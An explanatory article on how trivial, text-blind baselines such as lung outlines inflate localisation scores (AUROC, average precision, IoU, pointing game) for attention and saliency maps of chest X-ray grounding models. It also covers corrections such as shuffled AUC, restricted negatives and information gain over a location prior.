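# How trivial baselines inflate localisation scores for attention and saliency maps, and how test subsets expose it

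## Heatmaps, target regions and the scores that compare them

A heatmap gives every pixel of an image a score, which is higher where a model supposedly looks or finds its evidence. Researchers who train models on chest X-rays and radiologists' reports use heatmaps to show which part of an X-ray a sentence describes. They call this grounding, which means using a piece of text to find the region it describes. To check a heatmap, they report how well it overlaps with a target region, the pixels that annotators marked as the place the sentence refers to.

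A map can overlap the target region without depending on the sentence. *That's the Wrong Lung!* (McInerney, van de Meent and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from GLoRIA, a model that matches report sentences to regions of X-rays. For a sentence about the right lung, the map looked correct. When the researchers changed "right" to "left" and kept the same X-ray, the map barely changed. A sentence about an abnormality in another part of the chest also produced a similar map.

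The first of these maps would have received an acceptable overlap score, because the score compares one map with one target region, and for the original sentence both lie over the right lung. The failure shows only when someone supplies a second sentence, with a target region somewhere else, and compares the two maps. A test set contains many sentences, so a text-blind map (one that stays the same whatever sentence the user supplies) will miss some target regions. But if most target regions are large and lie in much the same place, as lungs do, the average score still looks respectable despite the misses.

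### How GLoRIA makes an attention map

GLoRIA produces attention maps, which are heatmaps made from the weights a model gives to patches of an image when it processes a text. Huang, Shen and colleagues developed it in *GLoRIA* (2021), using 191,229 frontal X-rays and their reports from CheXpert, a Stanford dataset. Newer models score far higher, but its method for making maps is still in use. *Attention Without Grounding* (2026) reports a similar problem in MedGemma, a recent medical model, where less attention falls inside the true target box than inside shifted or randomly placed boxes.

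The recipe is short. An image encoder, in this case a convolutional network, describes the X-ray as a 19 by 19 grid of regions and gives each region a vector, a list of numbers. A language model that learned from clinical notes gives each word a vector too. Further layers bring both kinds of vector into one space, where a word and a region that belong together should have a large dot product. A softmax then turns one word's dot products into weights:

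$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(t_i \cdot v_j / \tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{M} \exp(t_i \cdot v_k / \tau)}$$

where $t_i$ is the vector of word $i$, $v_j$ the vector of region $j$, $M$ the number of regions and $\tau$ a constant, the temperature, which controls how sharply the weights concentrate. The weights for a word add up to one over the whole image. If a word had dot products of 2, 1 and 0 with three regions, a temperature of 1 would give weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A temperature of 0.5 would give 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02.

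To get a single map for a sentence of $N$ words, McInerney and colleagues averaged the weights:

$$x_j = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} a_{ij}$$

They then enlarged the grid to the size of the X-ray by bilinear interpolation, which gives each pixel between grid points a weighted average of the neighbouring grid values.

GLoRIA is trained without location labels. The loss falls when an X-ray matches its own report better than it matches other reports in the batch. One part of the loss compares the whole image with the whole report, and another compares each word with a blend of regions weighted by the attention formula. Neither part forces the map to depend much on the words. If some regions have a large dot product with nearly every word, the softmax will give them more weight for nearly every sentence. McInerney and colleagues also tested GLoRIA's matching on X-rays from a different hospital,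 where guessing between the true sentence and a random one would be right 50% of the time. GLoRIA picked the true sentence 70.3% of the time with the whole-image vectors, but only 55.2% of the time with the word and region vectors that produce the map.

Averaging over the sentence weakens short cue words further. In "Small right pleural effusion is stable", one word in six changes when "right" becomes "left". If the other five vectors stayed as they were, at most a sixth of the total weight could move. (The language model adjusts each word's vector to its context, so in practice the other five can shift as well.)

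The softmax also produces a map for a sentence that refers to no particular place, because the weights must add up to one. McInerney and colleagues noticed that many of the models they examined highlighted the edges or corners of the image when they were wrong, and suspected that the weight was going to parts that look alike in most X-rays. They trained a variant of GLoRIA with one extra vector, tied to no part of the image, that could receive the weight instead.

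Attention weights are part of the computation that produces the model's output, while a saliency map is made afterwards to explain an output. *Saliency-Bench* defines a saliency map as a function of an image and a classifier, with one value per pixel. According to *Consistent explainable image quality assessment for medical imaging*, the first gradient method took the derivative of the output with respect to the input image, and later methods combine gradients with the network's internal activations or run the model repeatedly on changed inputs.

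### The reports and the boxes

The X-rays and reports in McInerney's tests come from *MIMIC-CXR* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019), which contains 227,835 imaging studies of 65,379 patients seen in the emergency department of a Boston hospital. The reports are ordinary clinical prose, and the images have no marks on them.

Wu, Agu and colleagues (2021), in *Chest ImaGenome Dataset for Clinical Reasoning*, added the marks, mostly by machine. One program drew boxes around up to 29 anatomical locations on each of 242,072 frontal X-rays. Another linked each sentence in the reports to the locations it mentions. The team then worked with clinicians to check and correct a sample of 1,000 images from 500 patients. McInerney's tests use these image-report pairs. The checking matters for any test that depends on "left" and "right", because most of the text program's false positives came from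 getting the side wrong.

The boxes mark anatomical regions rather than the disease itself. For "Mild bibasilar atelectasis", a slight collapse of lung tissue at the base of both lungs, the boxes include the two lower lung zones, as they should, but also both whole lungs. "No focal consolidation concerning for pneumonia" is a negative finding, meaning it reports that something is absent, and its target region is also both whole lungs. McInerney and colleagues concede that the boxes tend to be much larger than the real region of interest, and say the boxes are more useful for catching maps that land far from where they should. They partly addressed this by scoring three selected subsets of sentences separately.

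Two other collections have boxes around the findings themselves. *VinDr-CXR* (2020) contains 18,000 scans from two Vietnamese hospitals. Seventeen radiologists boxed 22 kinds of finding on these scans, using fixed labels rather than report sentences. For *PadChest-GR*, Coelho de Castro, Bustos and colleagues (2024) had radiologists at a Spanish hospital go through the reports of 4,555 studies sentence by sentence and box the positive findings. They were told to draw nothing for a diffuse finding if its boxes would cover more than half the image.

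### Scoring the overlap

Suppose an image has $P$ pixels, with $P_1$ inside the target region and $P_0$ outside it. Let $s_p$ be the heatmap's score at pixel $p$. For example, suppose an image has ten pixels, and the four in the target region rank first, second, fourth and seventh from the highest score to the lowest.

**AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random pixel inside the target region scores higher than a random pixel outside it, with a tie counting half:

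$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{P_1 P_0} \sum_{p \,\in\, \text{inside}} \; \sum_{q \,\in\, \text{outside}} \left( \mathbf{1}[s_p > s_q] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[s_p = s_q] \right)$$

The toy image has 24 such pairs, and the inside pixel scores higher in 20 of them, so the AUROC is 0.83. Scores unrelated to the region give an AUROC of 0.5 on average. GLoRIA got 69.07% on the full checked set, which McInerney and colleagues at first took as a sign of reasonable localisation.

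**Average precision** goes down the ranking and asks, at each pixel of the target region, what fraction of the pixels so far lie inside the region. It is the mean of those fractions:

$$\text{AP} = \frac{1}{P_1} \sum_{k=1}^{P} \text{Precision}(k)\, \ell_{(k)}$$

where $\text{Precision}(k)$ is the fraction of the top $k$ pixels that lie inside the region, and $\ell_{(k)}$ is 1 if the pixel at rank $k$ does and 0 if it does not. For the toy image the fractions are 1, 1, 3/4 and 4/7, and the mean is again about 0.83. GLoRIA's figure was 51.68%. Both AUROC and average precision depend only on the order of the pixels, so a sharp map and a washed-out one get the same score if they rank the pixels alike.

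**Intersection over union**, or IoU, compares two areas. It divides the area they share by the area they cover together:

$$\text{IoU}(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The target region is one of the areas. A heatmap has no outline, so someone has to choose a cut-off to get the other. **IoU at 5, 10 or 30%** keeps that share of the pixels, the highest-scoring ones, and compares them with the target region:

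$$\text{IoU@}k\% = \text{IoU}(\text{top } k\% \text{ of pixels},\ \text{target region})$$

In the toy image, the top 30% is three pixels, two of them inside the target region, so the score is 2/5. GLoRIA scored 3.79%, 6.69% and 20.10% at the three cut-offs. These scores are low partly because the cut-off limits the highest possible IoU. If the target region fills 40% of the image, the top 5% of pixels can reach an IoU of at most 12.5%. Radiologists also fall well short of 100%. Where two of them had boxed the same finding, Coelho de Castro and colleagues found a median IoU of 0.530 between the two sets of boxes.

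**The pointing game** scores a map by its single highest pixel. The map gets a hit if that pixel falls on the named object, and a miss otherwise. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2016) introduced the game for photographs.

$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits} + \text{misses}}$$

The toy map scores a hit because its top pixel lies inside the target region. Zhang and colleagues computed the hit rate for each object category and averaged over categories. They widened each target region by 15 pixels to avoid penalising coarse maps. They also called the pointing game trivial for images with large dominant objects, and a lung box on a chest X-ray is such an object.

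### Maps as evidence of grounding

In the original GLoRIA paper, Huang and colleagues wrote that the model could correctly identify the image regions for a given word. They supported this with four example attention maps, for the words "Pneumonia", "Pneumothorax", "Edema" and "Opacity". Later papers have added scores, and some make larger claims for them.

In *Generate to Ground*, Nützel, Dombrowski and Kainz (2025) trained Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, to generate X-rays from reports. To make a map for a phrase, they gave the model the phrase and a real X-ray with noise added, then averaged the attention weights over the words, layers and diffusion steps. On MS-CXR, a part of MIMIC-CXR with boxes for individual phrases, the maps had a mean IoU of 0.58 for atelectasis, compared with 0.296 for an earlier model, BioViL. For pneumothorax, air between the lung and the chest wall, the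 mean IoU was 0.34, compared with 0.109 for BioViL.

They also report a contrast-to-noise ratio, which needs no cut-off:

$$\text{CNR} = \frac{|\mu_{\text{in}} - \mu_{\text{out}}|}{\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{in}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{out}}^2}}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the map's values inside and outside the box. Because of the absolute value, a map that avoids the box can score as well as one that fills it.

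Nützel and colleagues argue that grounding performance can be used to assess whether a model has made proper use of both image and text. However, they also report that the map for the start marker, which comes before any word of the phrase in the model's text input, already works "remarkably well". They treat this map as the model's image bias, meaning what it would highlight from the image alone. Some of the phrase's meaning could reach the marker, because the language model they use reads a phrase in both directions. Still, if a map that depends mostly on the image does well on this test, a good score is weak evidence that the model used the phrase.

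In *SentZero*, Yoon, Lee and colleagues (2026) compute heatmaps much as GLoRIA does. They take a softmax over the similarities between a sentence and 1,369 image patches and enlarge the result by bilinear interpolation, but they use one vector for the whole sentence instead of averaging over words. In the pointing game on ChestX-Det10, a set of X-rays with boxes around abnormalities, SentZero scores 0.732 and GLoRIA 0.367. The paper also shows selected maps with the annotators' boxes drawn in, for prompts such as "There is bone fracture" and "There is pleural thickening", and concludes that the maps accurately highlight the diseased regions. These lesions are better evidence than a box around a whole lung because they are small, so a map is unlikely to land on one by chance. But each picture pairs one X-ray with one prompt, so a reader cannot tell whether "There is pleural thickening" would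 have highlighted the fracture just as strongly.

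## Calculating what a map can score without the text

The score a map can get without the text depends on how much of the image the target regions fill and how predictable their positions are. The annotators' boxes show both, so anyone who has the boxes can calculate this score before running a model. The calculation starts from coverage, the fraction of the image that the target region occupies, which is $a = P_1 / P$ in the notation above.

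### What an uninformative map scores

The least informed map possible ranks the pixels at random or gives them all the same value. In the pointing game, its highest pixel is a random point, which hits the target with probability $a$, the fraction of the image that the target covers. Zhang and colleagues add a 15-pixel margin around the target, which raises the chance of a random hit, proportionally most for small targets.

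For average precision, suppose someone goes down a random ranking and stops at any rank. On average, a fraction $a$ of the pixels so far will lie inside the target, so the average precision is about $a$. It is slightly more than $a$ because the metric takes its readings only at target pixels, and each of them counts itself. The exact average is

$$E[\text{AP}] = a' + (1 - a')\,\frac{H_P}{P}, \qquad a' = \frac{P_1 - 1}{P - 1}, \qquad H_P = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{P}$$

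where $a'$ is the fraction of the other pixels that lie inside the target. For the toy image of ten pixels, four of them in the target, this gives 0.53 instead of 0.4. On a 19 by 19 grid the excess is already below 0.02, and on a full-size X-ray it is negligible.

IoU needs an area. A box around the whole image shares the target with the target and covers the whole image together with it, so its IoU is $a$. If someone keeps a random fraction $b$ of the pixels instead, the shared area is about $ab$ and the IoU about

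$$\text{IoU} = \frac{ab}{a + b - ab}$$

AUROC is the exception because an uninformative map scores 0.5 at any coverage. In such a map, a random pixel inside the target is equally likely to score higher or lower than a random pixel outside it.

A map can score much higher than this without the text if it reflects a location prior, or knowledge of where target regions usually lie. McInerney and colleagues point out that the lungs take up most of a chest X-ray and are a good guess for the important region for any sentence. An outline of the lungs is therefore a natural trivial baseline, that is, a map made without the information the task is meant to test.

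### A lung outline on three kinds of sentence

Suppose an image has 100 equal units, with 25 in each lung and 50 in the background. The map gives every lung unit a score of 1 and every background unit a score of 0, and it is the same for every sentence.

The 50 lung units tie for first place, so some of the scores need a rule for ties. AUROC already counts a tie as half. For average precision, all tied units enter the ranking together, so each gets the precision of the whole group. For the pointing game, the highest pixel is a random choice among the tied units. Ties don't affect IoU because it compares the outline itself with the target.

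Suppose the sentence is "No effusion or pneumothorax", and the target is both lungs. The outline and the target are then identical, so every score is 1. All 50 units inside the target outrank all 50 outside, the precision of the group is 50/50, the shared area equals the combined area, and any top pixel is a hit.

Now suppose the sentence is about one lung.

- **AUROC:** There are 25 units inside the target and 75 outside, which makes 1,875 pairs. The target units beat the 50 background units in 25 × 50 = 1,250 pairs and tie with the other lung in 25 × 25 = 625. The AUROC is (1,250 + 312.5) / 1,875 = 0.83.
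- **Average precision:** Of the 50 units in the leading group, 25 lie in the target, so the precision is 0.5.
- **IoU:** The outline and the target share 25 units and together cover 50, which gives 0.5.
- **Hit rate:** A random lung unit lies in the correct lung half the time, so the rate is 0.5.

Finally, suppose the sentence describes a finding that fills 5 units inside one lung. Pairing each of these with each of the 95 other units gives 475 pairs. The finding's unit scores higher in the 250 pairs with background units and ties in the 225 pairs with the other 45 lung units, so the AUROC is (250 + 112.5) / 475 = 0.76. The finding covers 5 of the 50 units in the outline, so average precision, IoU and hit rate are all 0.1.

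If a test set has 70 sentences about both lungs, 20 about one lung and 10 about a small finding, the mean AUROC is

$$0.7 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0.833 + 0.1 \times 0.763 = 0.94$$

and the mean of each other score is

$$0.7 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.81$$

| Target region | AUROC | Average precision | IoU | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both lungs (50 units) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
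| One lung (25 units) | 0.83 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Finding inside a lung (5 units) | 0.76 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Mean over 70, 20 and 10 sentences | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

The first map gets these scores without any model reading a sentence, and they leave little room for a model that does read to score higher. A second map could mark the correct lung for each of the 20 one-lung sentences and use the outline for the rest. It would never confuse left and right, but its mean AUROC would be only 0.98, and its other means would be 0.91.

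### Why the scores disagree

For the small finding, the same map scores 0.76 on one metric and 0.1 on the others. The outline gets its AUROC by avoiding the background, which no target ever includes. Suppose a map marks a fraction $m$ of the image and the target lies wholly inside that area. Then

$$\text{AUROC} = 1 - \frac{m - a}{2(1 - a)}, \qquad \text{AP} = \text{IoU} = \text{hit rate} = \frac{a}{m}$$

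As the target shrinks, the AUROC falls towards a floor of $1 - m/2$, which is 0.75 for an outline that fills half the image ($m = 0.5$). The other three scores fall towards zero in proportion to coverage. If a finding shrinks from 1% of the image to 0.1%, the outline's AUROC falls from 0.753 to 0.750, while its average precision falls tenfold, from 0.02 to 0.002.

The same difference appears on real X-rays. McInerney and colleagues rescored GLoRIA after deleting every whole-lung box whose sentence also had a smaller box on the same side. The maps did not change, but average precision fell from 51.68% to 32.79%, while AUROC fell only from 69.07% to 64.67%. Average precision can even rise when the target is wrong. In a subset with small targets, they replaced each sentence's boxes with random ones from the rest of the dataset, and every model's average precision rose. They attributed the rise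 to the random boxes being larger.

IoU at a fixed cut-off also has the ceiling described earlier. The highest possible value is the smaller of the two areas divided by the larger, so for the top 10% of pixels it is 0.2 for both lungs, 0.4 for one lung and 0.5 for the 5-unit finding. If the outline's top ten units are spread evenly over both lungs, it scores 10/50 = 0.2 for both lungs, 5/30 = 0.17 for one lung and 1/14 = 0.07 for the finding. The mean over the 100 sentences is 0.18. No map could score more than 0.27 on this test set, so 0.18 is a better result than it looks beside an AUROC of 0.94.

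So a low IoU doesn't prove that little of the score could be earned without the text. IoU can still be useful for comparing maps. When McInerney and colleagues had a radiologist rate 50 maps from one of their models, IoU at 10% tracked the ratings of intuitiveness better than any other automatic score, while average precision hardly tracked them.

### Measuring from the baseline

The simplest correction is to compute the baseline's score on the same sentences and subtract it. In the example, the map that tells left from right gains 0.03 in AUROC over the outline and 0.10 in average precision. These gains are hard to compare because the outline leaves more room on one scale than on the other. Dividing by the available room puts them on one scale:

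$$\text{corrected score} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{baseline}}$$

With the outline as the baseline and a ceiling of 1, the left-right map scores 0.58 on AUROC and 0.53 on average precision, while the outline scores 0 on both. These scores depend heavily on the choice of baseline. If the baseline were an uninformative map, which has an AUROC of 0.5, the outline would score 0.89 on AUROC and the left-right map 0.95.

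The ceiling can be below 1. Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues (2016), in *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?*, studied maps that predict where people look in photographs. People do not all look at the same places, so the researchers estimated how well the gaze of an unlimited number of viewers would predict another group's gaze, and got an AUROC of 0.92. When they deleted 75% of the high-value pixels from a correct map, its AUROC fell to 0.67, which is 60% of the way from the ceiling to chance. For boxes on X-rays, the agreement between two radiologists could serve as the ceiling.

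Another option is to divide the score by the baseline, which is the coverage $a$. The outline's average precision is 1, 0.5 and 0.1 on the three kinds of sentence, and the coverage is 0.5, 0.25 and 0.05, so the ratio is always 2. This describes the outline well, because the outline puts twice as much weight on the lungs as a flat map does, whatever the sentence. The highest possible ratio is $1/a$, or 2, 4 and 20 for the three targets, so the outline reaches the maximum in the first case and a tenth of it in the last. Ratios become unstable when targets are very small. A finding that covers 0.1% of the image allows a ratio of up to 1,000, and a few such findings could dominate a mean. Averaging the scores and the coverages before dividing is safer, and here it gives 0.81 / 0.405, which is again 2.

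The same comparison works for the heat itself. For a map without negative values, the share of heat inside the target is

$$\text{heat share} = \frac{\sum_{p \,\in\, \text{inside}} s_p}{\sum_{p} s_p}$$

and a flat map has a heat share of exactly $a$. Hsu and Yu (2026), in *CSFINet-Based Multimodal MRI Image Segmentation and Survival Prediction*, report the two numbers side by side. They trained a model to outline brain tumours on MRI scans and computed saliency maps for 47 test patients. On average, 88.2% of the positive heat fell inside the tumour, which covered 10.9% of the area. The highest pixel fell inside the tumour in 97.6% of the slices they analysed, again against 10.9% for a random point.

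A gap this large is hard to explain by coverage. But a flat map is a weak baseline, because a tumour can only be inside the brain. If the brain filled 40% of each slice, a map colouring only the brain, evenly, would have a heat share of about 0.27. Hsu and Yu also report a hit rate of 98.4% with a 15-pixel margin and compare it with the same 10.9%, which understates the chance level. On their slices of 240 by 240 pixels, a square tumour of that area plus the margin would cover about a fifth of the slice. Their model was trained on tumour outlines and reads no text, so the result shows that its maps follow the tumour but has no bearing on whether a map follows a sentence.

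### Leaving out the easy pixels

AUROC compares the target with every pixel outside it. These pixels are called negatives, a term unrelated to negative findings. If most of them are empty background, the fix is to exclude the background from the comparison.

In *Per-Lesion Mask-Supervised Attention for Multi-Label Diabetic Retinopathy Lesion Detection*, Alghamdi, Alsolami and Saleh (2026) evaluated a model that makes a separate attention map for each of four kinds of lesion in photographs of the retina. These photographs show a bright disc on a black border. They counted only pixels inside the disc as negatives, so a map could not raise its score by avoiding the border. The AUROC was between 0.948 and 0.996, where chance is 0.5.

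They chose AUROC partly because, they argue, its value does not depend on the number or size of lesions, so scores can be compared between kinds of lesion. This is nearly true for lesions that take up little of the retina, as the rise from 0.750 to 0.753 above suggests, but not for targets as large as a lung. They also report average precision per pixel, and warn that it will be low for any map on a 32 by 32 grid, even one that lies on the lesion, because the grid is too coarse to follow a small lesion's edge.

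On the 100-unit image, the effect depends on where the boundary goes. Suppose the patient's body fills 80 units and only those are scored. For a one-lung sentence, the negatives are now the 25 units of the other lung, which tie with the target, and 30 units of other tissue, which score lower than the target. The outline's AUROC falls from 0.83 to 0.77 for that sentence and from 0.76 to 0.70 for the small finding. It stays at 1 for both lungs, and the mean over the test set is still 0.92.

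If only lung units count, the outline's AUROC is 0.5 for one lung and for the small finding, because every negative ties with the target. For both lungs there are no negatives, so the score is undefined and 70 of the 100 sentences drop out of the test. This is reasonable, since the outline is already the right answer for those sentences and scoring them cannot show whether a model used the text.

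Alghamdi and colleagues also measure how much of the attention stays on the retina:

$$\text{AIR} = \frac{\sum_i a_i r_i}{\sum_i a_i}$$

where $a_i$ is the attention at grid cell $i$, and $r_i$ is 1 inside the retina and 0 outside. This is the heat share with the whole organ as the target. It detects heat that leaks onto the border, but a lung outline would score a perfect 1 on the equivalent test for X-rays.

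### Taking the negatives from other targets

Researchers who predict where people look had to deal with a location prior long before these medical studies. (Their maps are also called saliency maps, but they predict human gaze and do not explain a model's output.) People tend to look near the centre of a photograph, partly because photographers put the subject there. A fixed blob at the centre therefore does well on AUROC, which this field calls AUC.

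Shuffled AUC removes that advantage by taking the negatives from places where people looked in other images:

$$\text{sAUC} = \frac{1}{|F|\,|N|} \sum_{p \,\in\, F} \; \sum_{q \,\in\, N} \left( \mathbf{1}[s_p > s_q] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[s_p = s_q] \right)$$

Here $F$ is the set of fixations (points where people's gaze rested) on this image, and $N$ is a sample of fixations from other images. The fixations in $N$ also cluster at the centre, so the blob's values are about as high at the points in $N$ as at those in $F$. Bylinskii and colleagues found that the blob scored 0.78 on ordinary AUC but only 0.51 on shuffled AUC.

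For grounding, let $F$ be the target pixels of one sentence and $N$ a sample of target pixels from other sentences. In the 100-unit example, all targets lie in the lungs, so every comparison is a tie and the outline scores 0.5 on all 100 sentences. Unlike restricting the score to lung pixels, this method needs no organ outline, because the other sentences' targets show where the easy area ends.

The method also lowers the scores of correct maps. If the sentences name the two sides equally often, half the negatives for a perfect map of the left lung fall in the left lung and tie, and the other half fall in the right lung and lose, so the map scores only 0.75. A perfect map for a sentence about both lungs scores 0.5. Bylinskii and colleagues describe the same effect in photographs, where a correct prediction scores no better than chance if people look mainly at the centre of an image.

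Kümmerer, Wallis and Bethge (2017), in *Saliency Benchmarking Made Easy*, show why this happens. They treat AUC as a guessing game. Someone draws one point from the fixations and one from the negatives, and a player has to say which is the fixation. If $p_{\text{fix}}$ and $p_{\text{neg}}$ are the probability densities of the two kinds of point, the best strategy is to choose $x_1$ over $x_2$ when

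$$\frac{p_{\text{fix}}(x_1)}{p_{\text{neg}}(x_1)} > \frac{p_{\text{fix}}(x_2)}{p_{\text{neg}}(x_2)}$$

Ordinary AUC draws negatives evenly from the whole image, so $p_{\text{neg}}$ is constant and the best map is the fixation density, including its concentration at the centre. In shuffled AUC, $p_{\text{neg}}$ is the centre bias, so the best map is the fixation density divided by the centre bias. Even a model that predicts gaze perfectly will lose points on shuffled AUC if its density isn't divided this way. Kümmerer and colleagues propose that a model should output one probability density, from which researchers derive a separate map for each metric.

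Jia and Bruce (2020), in *Revisiting Saliency Metrics*, object that shuffled AUC can favour maps that avoid the centre. The negatives cluster there, so a map with high values near the edges gives most of them low scores, even when people did look at the centre. The correction can also change which model scores higher. On one set of photographs, the model GBVS beats the model AWS on ordinary AUC (0.829 to 0.787) but loses on shuffled AUC (0.636 to 0.707).

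Their alternative, Farthest-Neighbor AUC, chooses the negatives more carefully:

1. For each image, compare the distribution of its fixations with that of every other image.
2. Keep the few images that are least similar. Jia and Bruce use five.
3. Draw the negatives from the fixations on those images, as many as there are fixations on the image under test.

The negatives are still places where people look, but they now tend to lie away from the correct answer. In one example, people looked near the centre, but the map's heat was near the edge. The map scored 0.540 on shuffled AUC, slightly better than chance, and 0.379 on the new metric.

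For the lungs, using the least similar targets as negatives comes close to a left-right test. The targets least similar to the left lung are those of sentences about the right lung. With these as negatives, a map of the left lung scores 1, the outline scores 0.5 and a map of the right lung scores 0. A sentence about both lungs still gives 0.5 because its target contains all the others.

However, the method restores some of the score that a map can get without using the image. On the same photographs, a fixed centre map scores 0.802 on ordinary AUC, 0.515 on shuffled AUC and 0.607 on the new metric. The number of neighbours controls how much of this score is restored, and if all the other images count as neighbours, the metric becomes shuffled AUC. Jia and Bruce also note that one image with fixations in a corner could become the farthest neighbour of all the others, which would make the negatives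 too easy, but they did not see this in their data. In a set of X-rays, a rare target at the edge of the image might have that effect.

### Information gain over a location prior

Information gain puts the location prior into the formula. It asks how much more probability a model gives to the correct places than the prior does:

$$\text{IG} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log_2 \frac{q(x_i \mid I_i)}{q_0(x_i)}$$

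where $q$ is the model's probability density, $q_0$ the baseline's, $x_i$ the $i$th fixation, $I_i$ the image it belongs to and $N$ the number of fixations. The baseline density stays the same for all images. The result is in bits per fixation. *Deep Gaze I* (2014) explains the unit through data compression: with a gain of one bit, a code based on the model needs one bit less per fixation, on average, than a code based on the baseline. *DeepGaze IIE* (2021) uses information gain as its main metric, with a centre bias as the baseline.

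For target regions, $x_i$ can run over the target pixels of a sentence, and the baseline can be the average of other patients' targets. In the example, the lung outline can serve as this baseline. As a density, it gives each lung unit a probability of 1/50, while a flat map gives every unit 1/100. The outline therefore gains $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit over the flat map on every sentence without using the text, but gains nothing when the outline itself is the baseline. *How close are we to understanding image-based saliency?* (2014) makes the same choice for photographs, arguing that research on image content should use the centre bias as its baseline, not a uniform map.

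A perfect map of one lung gives each of its units 1/25 and gains 1 bit over the outline. A perfect map of the 5-unit finding gives each unit 1/5 and gains $\log_2 10 = 3.32$ bits. A perfect map of both lungs gains 0. Over the 100 sentences, a model that read everything correctly would gain

$$0.7 \times 0 + 0.2 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 3.32 = 0.53 \text{ bits}$$

The map that only distinguishes left from right gains 0.2 bits, or 38% of the possible gain. *Deep Gaze I* reports this kind of percentage for photographs, with the real distribution of fixations as the upper limit. The 38% is more informative than the map's AUROC of 0.98 because it separates the part of the task that needs the sentence from the rest.

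Information gain needs real probabilities. A map that highlights only the wrong lung gives the target a probability of zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Bylinskii and colleagues avoid this by adding a tiny constant to both probabilities, but the penalty is still severe. When they used one viewer's fixations to predict everyone else's, the AUC was 0.80, slightly better than the centre blob's, but the information gain was −8.49 bits because the map was zero in so many places where other people looked.

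A softmax attention map has no exact zeros and sums to one over the grid, but its information gain depends on the softmax temperature. Lowering the temperature sharpens a word's map without changing the order of the regions, so the AUROC on the grid stays the same, while the information gain can fall steeply where the map concentrates on the wrong regions. Anyone who compares models by information gain should first set the sharpness of each map on separate data, or the score will partly measure how well the temperature suits the test.

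## Baselines that do not read the text

A corrected score depends heavily on its baseline, so it helps to build several baselines that ignore the sentence and score them on the same test sentences as the model. If the model beats a baseline, the information that baseline uses can't fully explain the model's score.

### How to build them

| Baseline | How to make it | What a higher score shows |
|---|---|---|
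| Uniform map | Give every pixel the same value | The map has some relation to the target regions |
| Centre point or centre Gaussian | Point at the middle pixel, or let the values fall off evenly around it | The score does not come only from targets lying near the centre |
| Whole-image box | Draw a box around the entire image | The score does not come only from targets being large |
| Organ outline | Mark the lungs on each X-ray with a segmentation program | The map picks out something within the organ |
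| Average target region | Average the training set's target regions pixel by pixel | The map uses the image or the sentence, not just the usual locations |
| Same model, empty or random sentence | Keep the model and the X-ray but replace the sentence | The sentence improves the map |
| Model trained on mismatched sentences | Repeat the training with a random sentence for each X-ray | The model learned something about location from the true pairs |

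The table lists the baselines by how much information and work they need, from least to most. The scores do not always rise accordingly. After training on mismatched sentences, GLoRIA scored worse than a flat map, for reasons explained below.

The whole-image box matters most when a benchmark counts a box as correct if its IoU with the target is at least 0.5. The whole-image box's IoU equals the coverage, so it is correct whenever the target fills at least half the image. In the 100-unit example, that includes all 70 sentences about both lungs. The lung outline is correct on those 70 and on the 20 one-lung sentences, where its IoU is exactly 0.5, so it reaches 90% accuracy without distinguishing left from right.

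To compute the average target region, bring $n$ training images to the same size and take

$$m_p = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_p^{(i)}$$

where $\ell_p^{(i)}$ is 1 if pixel $p$ lies inside the $i$th target region and 0 if it does not. In the pointing game, the highest pixel of this map is the best fixed guess on the training set, because it lies inside more targets than any other pixel.

For AUROC, the best fixed map is a weighted average. Consider two pixels, $p$ and $q$. Ranking $p$ above $q$ helps with targets that contain only $p$ and hurts with targets that contain only $q$. Each target counts in proportion to $1/(P_1 P_0)$, the factor in front of the sum in the AUROC formula. Targets that contain both pixels, or neither, make no difference. The best fixed map therefore ranks the pixels by

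$$m_p^{\text{AUROC}} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\ell_p^{(i)}}{P_1^{(i)} P_0^{(i)}}$$

Among targets that cover less than half the image, this gives more weight to smaller ones. If all the targets are the same size, the ranking is the same as with the plain average.

An average can beat an organ outline when findings cluster within the organ. Suppose the small findings in the 100-unit example all lie in the lowest 10 units of either lung. The average is then brighter in those 20 units than in the rest of the lungs. For a 5-unit finding, its average precision is 5/20 = 0.25, compared with 0.1 for the outline, and its AUROC is 0.92, compared with 0.76. Its scores on the other sentences stay the same. But the average doesn't adjust to a small or off-centre patient, as a lung outline does. Neither is always the stricter baseline, so it is best to report both.

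Any baseline that learns from annotations should learn only from the training set. If a researcher averages the test targets, each target contributes to the map that is supposed to predict it. For example, if one test target lies in a corner that no other target covers, an average of the training targets gives that corner zero, the same as empty background. An average of $n$ targets that includes the test target gives it $1/n$, which ranks it above all the background. The data should also be split by patient, because one patient may have several similar X-rays.

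Replacing the sentence with an empty one may produce a poor map for reasons unrelated to meaning, because an empty sentence is unlike anything the model saw in training. A sentence from another patient's report is more natural, but it often has almost the same target. The start-marker map that Nützel and colleagues examined in 2025 is close to an empty-sentence baseline, and it worked well on their X-rays.

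### Pointing at the centre of a photograph

The first measurements of such baselines come from photographs. When Zhang and colleagues introduced the pointing game in 2016, they included a baseline that always points at the centre of the image. They tested it on 4,952 photographs from PASCAL VOC07 and 40,137 from COCO, two collections with annotated everyday objects. The centre point hit the named object 69.5% of the time on VOC07 and 27.7% on COCO.

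They also defined a difficult subset for each object category. It contains the images in which objects of that category fill less than a quarter of the image and at least one other category is present. The size limit makes a lucky hit less likely, and the other category makes it possible for a map to highlight the wrong object. The centre point's accuracy fell to 42.6% on the difficult subset of VOC07 and 19.4% on that of COCO.

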